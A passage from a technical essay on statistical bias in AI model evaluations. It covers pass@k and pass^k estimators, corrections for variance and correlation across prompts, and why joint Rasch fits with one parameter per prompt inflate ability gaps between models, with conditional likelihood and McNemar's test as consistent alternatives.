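where f'' is the second derivative, which measures how sharply f curves. The second term is the bias of the plug-in estimate. It is positive where f curves upwards and negative where f curves downwards. The number of prompts, n, does not appear in it, so a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. More samples per prompt do help, and doubling k roughly halves the bias.

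The table below shows what three plug-in summaries of the example converge to as prompts are added. The consistency score is the average of (2r − 1)², where r is a prompt's observed rate. That square is 1 for a prompt that always gives the same result and 0 for one that fails half the time.

| Samples per prompt | Share with at least one failure | Variance of the rates | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
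| 1 | 4.0% | 0.0384 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 9.8% | 0.0189 | 0.922 |
| 16 | 17.2% | 0.0140 | 0.903 |
| True value | 20.0% | 0.0124 | 0.896 |

For a threshold count, the direction of the bias depends on the threshold. With four samples per prompt, any prompt that fails at least once has an observed failure rate of at least 25%, so both thresholds give the same count, 9.8% of prompts. That is less than half the true share of prompts that can fail (20%) and nearly twice the true share that fail at least a quarter of the time (5%).

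### Correcting the variance and the consistency score

The variance of the observed rates is the between-prompt variance plus within/k. With four samples, that is 0.0124 + 0.026/4 = 0.0189. To correct it, the evaluator has to subtract within/k, which is unknown but can be estimated from the same table. The average of r(1 − r) equals, in expectation, (k − 1)/k times the within-prompt variance. Dividing that average by k − 1 therefore gives within/k, and

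between ≈ variance of observed rates − average of r(1 − r)/(k − 1)

In the example, the average of r(1 − r) is 0.0195. Subtracting a third of that, 0.0065, from 0.0189 gives the correct 0.0124.

Wang derives this correction and explains why it matters most when comparing similar models. If two models have the same true rate on every question, the variance of the difference in their true rates is zero, but their observed rates will still differ. Wang also tried correcting for a small number of questions, but this only made the errors larger, so only the correction for a small number of samples is worth keeping. In a small test the corrected variance can be negative, which usually means that the data are too noisy to show any spread.

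The consistency score needs a similar correction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this score for 15 models on two agent benchmarks, with five runs per task. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the plug-in version with k runs is too high by 4p(1 − p)/k on average. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0.2 on average, although the true value is 0. If S is the published score, 1 − (5/4)(1 − S) removes the bias, so a score of 0.80 becomes 0.75. The correction doesn't change the order of models on this score, since all of them had five runs, but it matters when comparing studies with different numbers of runs. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that outcome consistency is low across all models, and the correction would lower it further.

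### Counting subsets of samples

There is a more general way to get unbiased estimates. Suppose x of the k samples on a prompt failed. Two independent samples both fail with probability p_i². There are k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different samples, and x(x − 1) of them consist of two failures. Every pair gives an unbiased estimate of p_i², and so does their average:

x(x − 1)/(k(k − 1))

The plug-in estimate, (x/k)², is too high because it also pairs each sample with itself, and a failed sample paired with itself always counts as two failures. Averaging the unbiased version over prompts and subtracting the square of the mean rate gives the same corrected variance as before. Tian and colleagues extend this from pairs to larger subsets to estimate the higher moments of the rates.

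The best-known use of the method is a metric for code generation. A programmer with a good set of unit tests can ask a model for several solutions and keep one that passes, so the metric, pass@m, is the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds. (It is usually written pass@k, but here k is the number of samples collected.) Drawing exactly m samples per problem and counting the problems with a success gives a noisy estimate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) instead drew 200 samples for each of 164 problems and averaged over every possible subset of m samples.

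Suppose c of the k samples are correct. There are C(k, m) ways to choose m samples, and C(k − c, m) of those choices contain only incorrect ones. The share of subsets with at least one correct answer is therefore

pass@m = 1 − C(k − c, m)/C(k, m)

The m samples in any subset are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^m, so this estimator is unbiased for 1 − (1 − p)^m. With 3 correct answers in 10 samples and m = 5, it gives 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The plug-in formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, or 0.83. Chen and colleagues warn against this formula, which is too low on average. It is also too low on average for the chance of at least one failure. In the 1,000-prompt example, that chance is 11.0% in five attempts, but the plug-in estimate from five samples averages 8.9%.

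For an agent that handles refunds or flight bookings, one success in several attempts is not enough. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, therefore proposed the chance that all m attempts succeed. They wrote it with a caret, as pass^m, and its unbiased estimator is

pass^m = C(c, m)/C(k, m)

averaged over tasks. On their retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, but in eight attempts out of eight only about 25% of the time. If every task had a success rate of 61%, the second figure would have been 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and much less so on others, which the average alone would not have revealed.

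Some evaluators choose the plug-in formula knowingly. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and reported pass^20, using (c/20)^20 for each task. With 20 runs, the unbiased estimate is just the share of tasks that passed every run, which their results also include:

| Model | Reported pass^20 | Share of tasks that passed all 20 runs |
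|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 22.0% | 16.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 13.8% |

For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-sol, the unbiased estimate lies outside the reported 95% interval. Kimi-K3 and Claude Opus 4.6 also swap places, by a margin of only two tasks. The reported figure for Claude Opus 5 matches the unbiased one to two decimal places. The plug-in formula could produce this match only if no task passed between 15 and 19 of its 20 runs, so this row probably comes from the unbiased formula. If so, Claude Opus 5's score, the highest in the table, isn't comparable with the others.

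Li and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks. But the plug-in formula barely helps on difficult tasks, since a task with 10 successes out of 20 adds about one millionth to the total, while a task with 19 adds 0.36. Nearly all the extra score comes from tasks that the model almost always completes, and the bias is large for those tasks. A task with a true success rate of 95% has a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, but the plug-in estimate averages 52%. Reporting pass^5 from the same 20 runs would be better, because its unbiased estimate is above zero for any task with at least five successes.

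An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to be useful. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, ranked 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems with up to 80 runs per problem. On one set, ranking by average accuracy settled on the final order after about 44 runs, while ranking by pass@m took about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On the other two sets, the pass@m rankings often did not settle at all. However, the final order was based on average accuracy, and a model with varied answers can have a lower average than its rival but a higher pass@8. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect real differences between the models rather than noise.

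### Which summaries can be unbiased

Counting subsets works for p², (1 − p)^m and many other targets, but it can't work for every target. With k samples on a prompt, an unbiased estimate of f(p_i) exists only if f is a polynomial of degree k or less.

The proof is short. Any estimate based on the count assigns some number g(x) to each possible number of failures x. Its average value is

Σ g(x) × C(k, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(k − x)

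where the sum runs over x from 0 to k. Multiplied out, every term is a polynomial in p of degree k, so the sum is a polynomial of degree at most k. An unbiased estimate must have an average equal to f(p) for every p from 0 to 1, so f must be such a polynomial too. Using the order of the samples doesn't help, because averaging over all orders gives an estimate based on the count with the same expected value. In the other direction, counting subsets gives unbiased estimates of p, p² and so on up to p^k, and the evaluator can combine them into any polynomial of degree k or less. *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) states this rule and adds that the subset formula has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate of a power of p.

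The rule excludes many common summaries. Whether a prompt can fail at all is a function that jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as p rises above zero, and whether it fails more often than not is a function that jumps at one half. Neither is a polynomial, because polynomials are continuous. Log-odds are excluded because they go to infinity at 0 and 1, where polynomials stay finite. Pass@m with m larger than k is a polynomial of too high a degree, so predicting the results of more attempts than the evaluator made requires extra assumptions.

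Adding prompts doesn't get around the rule. Suppose an evaluator takes one sample per prompt and wants to know how often the model contradicts its own most common answer. In one population, every prompt has a failure rate of 0.5. In another, half the prompts have a failure rate of 0 and half have a rate of 1. Half the samples fail in both populations, however many prompts the test has, but the model contradicts its most common answer half the time in the first and never in the second. For any target that the rule excludes, there is a pair of populations like this, with the same first k moments but different true values. Even a joint analysis of all prompts can't tell them apart without assumptions.

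The same problem arises in measuring calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that no unbiased estimate of the average absolute gap between the two exists, even in the simplest setting. It instead uses an estimator whose average never exceeds the true gap. The share of prompts with at least one observed failure is the same kind of lower bound, because on average it never exceeds the share of prompts that can fail.

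An evaluator can also keep the biased summary and relabel it as the quantity it does estimate. A figure of 9.8% is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a prompt fails at least once in four attempts, though a poor estimate of the share of prompts that can fail. Majority verdicts can be relabelled in the same way. Wang considers two models that answer every question correctly 60% and 90% of the time. A majority vote over enough samples makes both perfect, which hides the large gap between them. With five samples, the vote is right 68% of the time for the first model and 99% for the second. These figures are the right target if the deployed system will take a vote among five answers, but they differ from both the models' single-answer accuracy and their accuracy under unlimited voting.

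### Correlations between per-prompt scores

Developers often want to know whether two models fail on the same prompts, for example before using one to check the other's work. The obvious test is to correlate their observed rates across prompts, but noise makes this correlation too weak. If the two models' samples are independent, their errors leave the covariance unchanged on average. They do add to each model's variance, which is in the denominator of the correlation. The result is

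observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R_A × R_B)

where R, the reliability of a model's observed rates, is between/(between + within/k). This is the share of the variance in the observed rates that reflects real differences between prompts.

In the example, R is 0.32 with one sample per prompt, 0.66 with four and 0.88 with 16. Suppose two models have the same failure rate on every prompt. With four samples each, the correlation between their observed rates would be 0.66, and adding prompts would only narrow the interval around 0.66. A developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the models have partly different weaknesses and make good checks on each other.

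The correction divides the observed correlation by √(R_A × R_B). The evaluator estimates each model's reliability, R, by dividing the corrected variance by the variance of the observed rates. If both reliabilities are 0.66, an observed correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.76. When only one score is noisy, as in a correlation between failure rate and prompt length, the divisor is √R for that score. The correction is unstable when R is small and can produce correlations above 1.

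It also fails if the two scores share samples, because their errors are then correlated. Suppose a developer measures every prompt before and after an update and correlates the earlier failure rate with the change. If the update did nothing and each measurement used four samples per prompt, the correlation in the example would be −0.41. The prompts that failed most before the update would seem to have improved most, as with the 16 prompts in the histogram. The developer can avoid this by using half of the earlier samples to calculate the failure rate and the other half to calculate the change.

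Noise of this kind also undermines attempts to remove bad questions from a benchmark. One method is to look for questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. Wang argues that when models' answers vary a lot from run to run, evaluators can't reliably conclude from such results that the questions are bad.

### Splitting a budget to measure self-consistency

The biased summaries also change the best way to use a budget. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) works this out for prompts with a yes-or-no answer. The self-consistency error is the probability that a new answer disagrees with the model's more common one. If p is the chance of a "yes", this error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. That function has a corner at p = 1/2, so it isn't a polynomial and has no unbiased estimate.

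The plug-in version is too low, because whichever answer happens to be more common in the sample counts as the model's usual one. Nowak shows that the bias on a prompt is at most 1/√(2πk), and that it is largest when p is one half. Averaged over n random prompts with k samples each, the plug-in estimate has an expected squared error of at most

1/(8n) + 1/(πk) + 1/(2nk)

The first term comes from the choice of prompts, the second from the bias and the third from the randomness of the answers. If the budget allows B samples in total, so that n × k = B, the third term is fixed. The sum of the other two is smallest when

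n = √(πB/8) and k = √(8B/π)

Both grow with the square root of the budget. For 10,000 samples, the formula gives about 63 prompts with 160 samples each.

Taking many samples from each of a few prompts would be a very poor way to estimate the mean rate, since one sample per prompt is best when new prompts cost nothing. In the 1,000-prompt example, the standard error of the mean would be 0.20 points with 10,000 prompts and 1.4 points with 63. Estimating the self-consistency error takes more samples per prompt because the evaluator has to find out which answer is more common on each prompt.

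Nowak's split minimises an upper bound that allows for the worst case, in which every prompt has a rate of one half. In the example, only 5% of prompts have that rate, and the bias on the others is negligible with even a moderate number of samples. The best use of the same budget would be about 20 samples on each of 500 prompts, which would give a typical error of 0.6 points, compared with 1.3 for Nowak's split. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best choice is about 40 samples on each of 250 prompts, and the ideal number of samples per prompt grows only with the cube root of the budget. A small pilot can show how many prompts have rates near one half.

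An evaluator needs fewer samples per prompt if they can accept a slightly different measure, the chance that two answers to the same prompt disagree. This chance is 2p(1 − p), a polynomial of degree two, so two samples per prompt give an unbiased estimate and the rest of the budget can go to more prompts. The self-consistency error is always between half the disagreement rate and the full rate. In the example, the disagreement rate is 5.2%, so the self-consistency error must be between 2.6% and 5.2%. Its true value is 4%.

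## Giving every prompt its own parameter in a likelihood

An evaluator can fit one statistical model to the whole table of scores, with a parameter for every prompt and another for every AI model, instead of estimating each prompt's rate from its own samples. A joint likelihood fit chooses all the parameters together to make the observed scores as probable as possible. With only one AI model, the fit adds nothing, because the best-fitting rate for each prompt is its observed rate. The fit is useful for comparing AI models because it separates each one's ability from the difficulty of the prompts it was given. But if each prompt has only a few answers, errors in the prompt parameters distort the comparison, and adding prompts doesn't help.

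### The Rasch model and the case for a joint fit

The simplest version is the model that Georg Rasch published in 1960 for educational tests. If a score of 1 marks a pass, then

log-odds that model m passes prompt i = θ_m − b_i

where θ_m is the model's ability and b_i is the prompt's difficulty. A model passes half the time on a prompt whose difficulty equals its ability. If A's ability exceeds B's by log 2, or about 0.69, then A's odds of passing are twice B's on every prompt. Adding the same number to all abilities and difficulties changes no prediction, so the evaluator has to fix the scale, for example by making the abilities average zero.

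If the answers are independent given these parameters, the probability of the whole table is the product of the probabilities of its cells. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), shows how to maximise this probability. A model's ability goes up if it passes more prompts than the current values predict, and down if it passes fewer. A prompt's difficulty goes down if more models pass it than predicted, and vice versa. At the maximum, the predicted number of passes equals the observed number for every model and every prompt.

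The main advantage of this approach is that the models need not all have answered the same prompts. Truong and Koyejo cite LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems with results for 72 models. Only 88.8% of the model-problem pairs have results, because the older models were evaluated on earlier versions with 713 or 880 problems. Plain averages would therefore compare scores on different sets of problems.

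Suppose model A passes 73% of a set of easy prompts, model B passes 50% of a set of hard ones, and model C passes 73% of the easy set and 27% of the hard set. If the prompts within each set are equally difficult, C's log-odds of passing fall from 1 on the easy set to −1 on the hard set, so the hard prompts are 2 units harder. A does as well as C on the easy set, while B's log-odds are 1 unit higher than C's on the hard set. B is therefore more able than A, although its pass rate is 23 points lower.

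However, if every model answered every prompt, the fit ranks the models in the same order as their averages. The fitted abilities make each model's predicted number of passes equal its observed number, and a higher ability always predicts more passes, so a model with more passes gets a higher ability. Adjusting for difficulty then changes only the size of the gaps between models.

The fit is also easy to compute. In a complete table, all prompts with the same number of passes get the same estimated difficulty, so they can be grouped. Haberman (2006), in *Joint and Conditional Estimation for Implicit Models for Tests With Polytomous Item Scores*, similarly grouped 2,720 people by their total scores on a 71-item English test, which reduced 193,120 responses to a table of at most 12,000 counts.

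### Neyman and Scott's result

The problem with this approach was known before the Rasch model. In *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*, Neyman and Scott (1948) considered an instrument that measures each of many quantities a few times. They wanted to estimate the instrument's precision, which is the same for all the measurements. They called this shared parameter "structural" and the unknown quantities "incidental".

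An evaluation with graded scores has the same form. Suppose a grader marks every answer out of 100, and

score of sample j on prompt i = μ_i + noise

where μ_i is the prompt's true mean score and the noise is normal with variance σ² on every prompt. The log-likelihood of k samples on each of n prompts is, apart from a constant,

−(nk/2) × log σ² − (1/(2σ²)) × ΣΣ (score_ij − μ_i)²

For any σ², the best value of μ_i is the average of the k scores on that prompt. Substituting these averages and maximising over σ² gives

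estimated σ² = (1/(nk)) × ΣΣ (score_ij − average_i)²

The k scores on a prompt have an expected sum of squared distances from the true mean of kσ². Their own average is always at least as close to them, and the expected sum falls by k × σ²/k, the part that comes from the error in the average. That leaves (k − 1)σ² per prompt. Dividing by k, the estimate converges to

((k − 1)/k) × σ²

as prompts are added. With two samples per prompt, it converges to half the true variance. If the true standard deviation is 10 points, the fit reports 7.1, whether the test has a thousand prompts or a million. Zhang (2026), in *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters*, explains the bias as a miscount. Each prompt uses up one of its k observations to estimate its mean, but the formula still divides by k.

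The plug-in estimate understates within-prompt variance for pass/fail scores by the same factor, and multiplying by k/(k − 1) corrects the estimate here too. Neyman and Scott agreed that the correction was easy but called this "beside the point", because the corrected estimate is no longer the maximum-likelihood one. They wanted to show that maximum likelihood, despite its excellent record, could fail when the number of parameters grows with the data.

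*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) argues that the inconsistency comes from an ill-defined statistical model rather than from maximum likelihood, which becomes consistent once the model is recast. With two samples per prompt, for instance, an evaluator could analyse only the difference between the two scores. The prompt's mean cancels, the variance of the difference is 2σ², and maximum likelihood estimates it consistently. Whether the method or the model is at fault, the practical advice is not to estimate a free mean for every prompt alongside σ².

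### Two models and one answer each

With pass/fail scores, the bias affects the comparison between models. Suppose models A and B each answer every prompt once, and the Rasch model holds exactly. We want to estimate the difference in their abilities, β = θ_A − θ_B. Each prompt has four possible results.

If both models pass a prompt, lowering its difficulty makes that result more probable, whatever the value of β. The best-fitting difficulty is therefore minus infinity, where both models are certain to pass. If both fail, it is plus infinity. Prompts on which the models agree therefore don't affect the estimate of β.

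If exactly one model passes, the predicted number of passes on that prompt must equal one. A's and B's pass rates on it therefore add up to 1, which puts the difficulty exactly halfway between the two abilities. Call A's pass rate there q, so that B's is 1 − q. The log-odds of q are β/2. The probability that only A passes is then q × q, and the probability that only B passes is (1 − q) × (1 − q). With n_A prompts that only A passed and n_B that only B passed, the likelihood is

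q^(2n_A) × (1 − q)^(2n_B)

which is largest at q = n_A/(n_A + n_B). The log-odds of this q are log(n_A/n_B). Since they equal β/2,

estimated β = 2 × log(n_A/n_B)

On a prompt of any difficulty, the chance that only A passes divided by the chance that only B passes equals A's odds of passing divided by B's, which is e^β. As prompts are added, n_A/n_B therefore converges to e^β and log(n_A/n_B) to β. The joint fit instead converges to 2β, twice the true value.

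Suppose A passes 60 prompts that B fails, and B passes 30 that A fails. The joint fit gives A a pass rate of 2/3 on these 90 prompts and B a pass rate of 1/3. Their odds are 2 and 1/2, so the estimated odds ratio is 4. The consistent estimate of the odds ratio is 60/30, or 2.

The fit overestimates the odds ratio because it sorts the prompts by their results. If the odds ratio really is 2, A passes a halfway prompt 58.6% of the time and B passes it 41.4% of the time, so they agree on about 49% of such prompts. The fit assigns an infinite difficulty to every prompt they agree on, which leaves only the prompts they disagree on in the middle, and A passes two thirds of those. *On the Relationships Between Sum Score Based Estimation and Joint Maximum Likelihood*, by del Pino, San Martín and colleagues, gives a similar explanation for school tests, where the fit in effect treats people with equal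 total scores as equally able and ignores the possibility that some of them are in the wrong group.

The error bar is also wrong. The usual 95% interval from the joint fit runs from 2.2 to 7.4 and excludes the consistent estimate, whose interval is 1.3 to 3.1. With ten times as many prompts in the same proportions, the joint interval narrows to 3.3 to 4.9. The joint fit understates its uncertainty even when the models are equally able and doubling the gap leaves it at zero. A test for a difference at the 5% level would then give a false positive about 17% of the time.

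The same arithmetic applies to any comparison with one answer per prompt under each of two conditions, such as a model before and after a safety update. Chamberlain shows in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* that, for grouped data such as repeated observations of the same people or comparisons of siblings, joint maximum likelihood is generally inconsistent when the number of groups grows but the number of observations per group stays fixed.

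The Poisson model, the standard model for counts, is an exception. Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner (2026) note in *Orthogonal Moments in Likelihood Models* that giving every unit its own parameter does not make the estimate inconsistent in this model. Suppose an evaluator counts the factual errors in each answer, and on every prompt A's expected number of errors is ρ times B's. The joint fit then estimates ρ as A's total errors divided by B's, which is consistent. By contrast, when Bonhomme and colleagues simulated a logistic model with 1,000 units and five observations on each, an estimator that plugged in estimates of the unit parameters was biased, and the bias grew with the size of the true effect.

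### Prompts take the place of people

Psychometricians usually describe this problem the other way round. A school test may have 40 questions and 100,000 pupils, and its designers want to know how difficult the questions are. Each new pupil adds an ability parameter but only 40 answers, so the pupils' abilities are the incidental parameters and the estimates of question difficulty are biased. del Pino and colleagues credit a 1980 book by E. B. Andersen with the proof that joint estimates are inconsistent for tests with two questions. Ghosh (1995), in *Inconsistent maximum likelihood estimators for the Rasch model*, extended the proof to any fixed number of questions.

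Most AI evaluations have many prompts and few models, so the prompts' difficulties are the incidental parameters and the bias is in the estimates of the models' abilities. The bias depends on the number of responses per prompt, R, which is the number of models times the number of samples from each.

For models of similar ability, the size of the bias follows from the plug-in formula. A small step in log-odds changes a pass rate by p(1 − p) times the step. To turn a difference in pass rates into a gap in ability, the fit in effect divides by the average of p(1 − p), using each prompt's overall share of passes as p. Such a plug-in average comes to only (R − 1)/R of the true one, so the gap is too large by a factor of about

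R/(R − 1)

At R = 2, this gives the doubling. For school tests, Andersen proposed the matching correction, which multiplies the estimated difficulties by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of questions. The correction is only approximate when K is larger than 2. With two samples from each of two models, the formula gives a factor of 1.33, but the actual factor is 1.40 if the true gap between the models is 2 and every prompt lies halfway between them.

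Truong and Koyejo list the sizes of many benchmark tables. With one score per cell, the formula gives these factors for a few of them:

| Data | Models or agents | Prompts | Approximate inflation of ability gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any comparison of two models | 2 | any number | 2.00 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 14 | 812 | 1.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | 48 | 12,257 | 1.02 |
| SWE-bench (software issues) | 134 | 500 | 1.01 |

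Truong and Koyejo advise that joint fitting works well in practice for benchmarks with more than 100 questions. Their figure comes from treating AI models as the people taking a school test and considering how the estimated question difficulties behave as more models are added. The advice is reasonable for estimating difficulties, because each model's ability is then estimated from more than 100 answers. But having more than 100 questions doesn't make joint fitting reliable for comparing models. If two models answer each of the 12,257 questions in MMLU-Pro once, the joint fit still doubles the gap between them. Taking five samples per question from each model would reduce the factor to about 1.11, as would having ten models with one sample each.

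A common check on simulated data can miss the problem. Truong and Koyejo simulate 100 models and 50 questions, fit the Rasch model jointly and compute the correlation between estimated and true abilities. Doubling every estimate would leave that correlation unchanged. Their plot of estimates against true values is a better check, because the doubled estimates would follow a line steeper than the diagonal.

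Winsteps, a program for Rasch analysis, uses joint estimation. *JMLE is inconsistent!*, by the program's makers, accepts that the method is inconsistent but defends it on the grounds that the bias is inconsequential for most datasets and easy to correct in the rest. This defence is fair for a table with dozens of models, where the bias is a few per cent and the ranking is unaffected. It is weaker for tables with gaps, where some prompts may have answers from 50 models and others from only three. A single factor no longer describes the bias in such tables, so corrections based on one R for the whole table may not be enough.

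### When both sides grow

The inconsistency disappears if the number of responses per prompt grows along with the number of prompts. Haberman (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Exponential Response Models*, showed this for tests in which everyone answers every question and the numbers of people and questions both increase without limit. Each ability and difficulty is then estimated from more and more answers, and R/(R − 1) approaches 1.

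*Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to tables in which most cells are empty. With r people and a comparable number of questions, the result holds if each person answers each question with probability equal to some constant times log(r)/r. Much below that level, the table tends to split into groups of people and questions with no answers connecting them, and no method can put those groups on one scale. The same would happen if a benchmark replaced all its prompts at once and nobody ran any of the old models on the new ones.

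Their theorem assumes that the ratio of rows to columns in the table stays within fixed limits as both grow. Their example from language learning has 2,587 people and 2,125 questions, whereas WebArena's table has 58 times as many prompts as agents and MMLU-Pro's has 255 times as many prompts as models. The theorem gives little assurance about tables like these, which have few agents or models.

A consistent estimate can also have an inaccurate error bar. Bonhomme and colleagues give the example of logistic network models in which every member has its own parameter. The joint estimate converges to the truth, but its bias shrinks no faster than its standard error. An MMLU-Pro table with 48 models could have the same problem. A true gap of 2 between two models would be overestimated by about 0.04. If p(1 − p) averages 0.15, the standard error of the gap is only about 0.03, so a 95% interval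 would miss the true gap roughly a quarter of the time. Haberman's 2006 report also finds the intervals from joint estimation less than satisfactory. It suggests using the joint estimates as starting values for a conditional fit, which removes the incidental parameters before estimating the rest.

### What a penalty repairs

Infinite estimates are a separate problem that can arise even in large tables. In Haberman's English test, one person out of 2,720 got the maximum score, which alone meant that finite joint estimates did not exist. In AI evaluations, some prompts are so easy or so hard that every model gets the same result.

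Truong and Koyejo recommend a prior distribution for such cases. The evaluator assumes in advance that difficulties follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then picks the most probable set of values given the prior and the data. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of b_i²/(2s²) from the log-likelihood for every prompt, where b_i is measured from the centre of the prior. The penalty grows as b_i moves away from the centre, which keeps all the estimates finite. Truong and Koyejo suggest setting s between 1 and 2.

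With the penalty, agreements affect the estimated ability gap again. At a finite difficulty, two equally able models are more likely to agree than two unequal ones, so each agreement moves the estimate towards zero. The size of this effect depends on s and on the number of agreements. The estimate is still inconsistent, because the fit still estimates one difficulty per prompt from the same few answers.

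The table below shows the estimated odds ratio for the two models, one of which passed 60 prompts that the other failed, and failed 30 that the other passed. The prompts on which they agree are split equally between passes and failures, and the prior is centred halfway between the two abilities.

| Prior standard deviation of difficulties | 200 prompts, 110 agreements | 1,000 prompts, 910 agreements |
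|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Consistent estimate | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A prior standard deviation of 1.5 happens to give the right answer in the smaller test, but in the larger one it shrinks the estimated difference between the models almost to zero. The models agree on so many prompts in the larger test as to imply that the difficulties vary far more than the prior allows. The penalised fit accounts for this agreement partly by making the models' estimates more alike.

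Estimating s in the same maximisation doesn't solve the problem. If all the difficulties equal the centre of the prior, the prior density grows without limit as s shrinks to zero, so the fit would make every prompt equally difficult. Truong and Koyejo choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation: they try several values and keep the one that best predicts held-out answers. This avoids forcing the difficulties to be equal, but good predictions don't guarantee an unbiased estimate of the gap. A prior can be part of a consistent method if the evaluator averages over all the possible difficulties instead of picking the most probable one for each prompt.

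### Why the average escapes

The plain average has no such problem because it doesn't use estimates of individual prompts' difficulty. In the test with 200 prompts, A passes 115 and B passes 85, a difference of 15 percentage points. Like a single model's average, this difference is unbiased even with one answer per prompt.

The joint fits also estimate averages correctly. In Neyman and Scott's model, the average of the fitted prompt means is the plain average of all the scores, which is unbiased, even though the same fit underestimates the noise variance by half at k = 2. In the unpenalised Rasch fit, A's fitted pass rate is 2/3 on the 90 disagreements, 1 on the 55 prompts that both models passed and 0 on the 55 that both failed. These rates average 57.5%, exactly A's observed score. The fit gives correct average pass rates on these prompts, but its estimate of the gap in log-odds is biased,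 because converting scores into that gap depends on each prompt's difficulty.

The 15-point difference and the odds ratio of 2 measure different things. In the larger test, where the same 90 disagreements are spread over 1,000 prompts, the difference falls to 3 points while the consistent estimate of the odds ratio is still 2. A developer who wants to know how many more tasks a model will complete needs the difference in averages. The odds ratio is more useful for predicting how the models compare on easier or harder prompts, provided the Rasch model holds there as well. It can be estimated consistently even from one answer per model on each prompt, using only the number of prompts that each model alone passed.

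## Removing the prompt parameters before estimating

The prompts on which two models disagree give a consistent estimate of the odds ratio because each prompt's difficulty cancels out. Some statisticians look for such cancellations first and estimate only the parameters that remain, so they don't have to assume anything about how hard the prompts are or how widely their difficulty varies. Georg Rasch made this a requirement of good measurement in 1961. Tutz (2024), in *Invariance of comparisons*, quotes Rasch's rule that a comparison between two individuals should not depend on which test items the examiner used.

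### Conditioning on the number of passes

Suppose models A, B and C each answer every prompt once, and the Rasch model holds. Write w_A for e^(θ_A), and likewise for B and C, so that A's odds of passing prompt i are w_A × e^(−b_i). The probability that only A passes is then

w_A × e^(−b_i)/D_i

where D_i is the product of (1 + w × e^(−b_i)) over the three models. The probabilities that only B or only C passes are the same except that w_B or w_C replaces w_A. Dividing the first by the sum of all three removes everything that depends on the prompt:

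P(only A passes, given that exactly one model passes) = w_A/(w_A + w_B + w_C)

The same happens when two models pass, since every such result contains the factor e^(−2b_i)/D_i:

P(A and B pass, given that exactly two pass) = w_A w_B/(w_A w_B + w_A w_C + w_B w_C)

The number of passes is therefore a sufficient statistic for the prompt's difficulty. Once we know how many models passed, we learn nothing more about the difficulty from which ones passed, but we do learn about the models' abilities.

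The denominators are elementary symmetric functions. With any number of models, γ_s is the sum, over all ways of choosing s models, of the product of their w's. If s_i models pass prompt i, the conditional likelihood is

Π_i (product of w over the models that passed prompt i)/γ_(s_i)

A prompt that every model passes, or that none does, contributes a factor of 1 and has no influence. As an example, take the 140 prompts on which three models disagree:

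| Models that passed | Prompts | Models that passed | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 40 | A and B | 40 |
| Only B | 20 | A and C | 20 |
| Only C | 10 | B and C | 10 |

The conditional likelihood is largest when w_A, w_B and w_C are in the ratio 4:2:1, which makes A's odds of passing twice B's, and B's twice C's. A joint fit to the same table, with a free difficulty for every prompt, would give 2.9 for both odds ratios.

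The table also allows a check on the Rasch model itself. Truong and Koyejo describe a test by Andersen that groups test-takers by total score and fits each group separately. The same test can group prompts by how many models passed them. Here the prompts with one pass and those with two both give 4 to 2 to 1, as they should if the Rasch model holds. The check is impossible with only two models and one answer from each, because only one group is informative.

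If the Rasch model holds, a model's total number of passes is also sufficient for its ability, meaning that the total contains all the information about ability. Truong and Koyejo conclude that reporting a mean score implicitly assumes the Rasch model. This is true if the mean is used to estimate ability, but estimating the mean rate requires no such assumption. They also use sufficiency to find invalid questions. If total scores are sufficient, no item should correlate negatively with the total. They searched nine benchmarks for items that break this and related rules and produced lists of 50 suspicious questions. Human experts confirmed up to 42 in a list as invalid.

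### Two models and McNemar's test

With two models, only the prompts that exactly one of them passes affect the estimate. On each of these prompts, the chance that A is the one that passes is e^β/(1 + e^β), where β is A's ability minus B's. The conditional likelihood is therefore that of a coin tossed once per disagreement, and it is highest when e^β = n_A/n_B, where n_A is the number of prompts only A passes and n_B the number only B passes. In the example with 60 disagreements in A's favour and 30 in B's, this gives the odds ratio of 2.

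If the models are equally able, the coin is fair. McNemar's test asks how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For 60 against 30, the answer is about 0.2% of the time. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the exact binomial version to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation,

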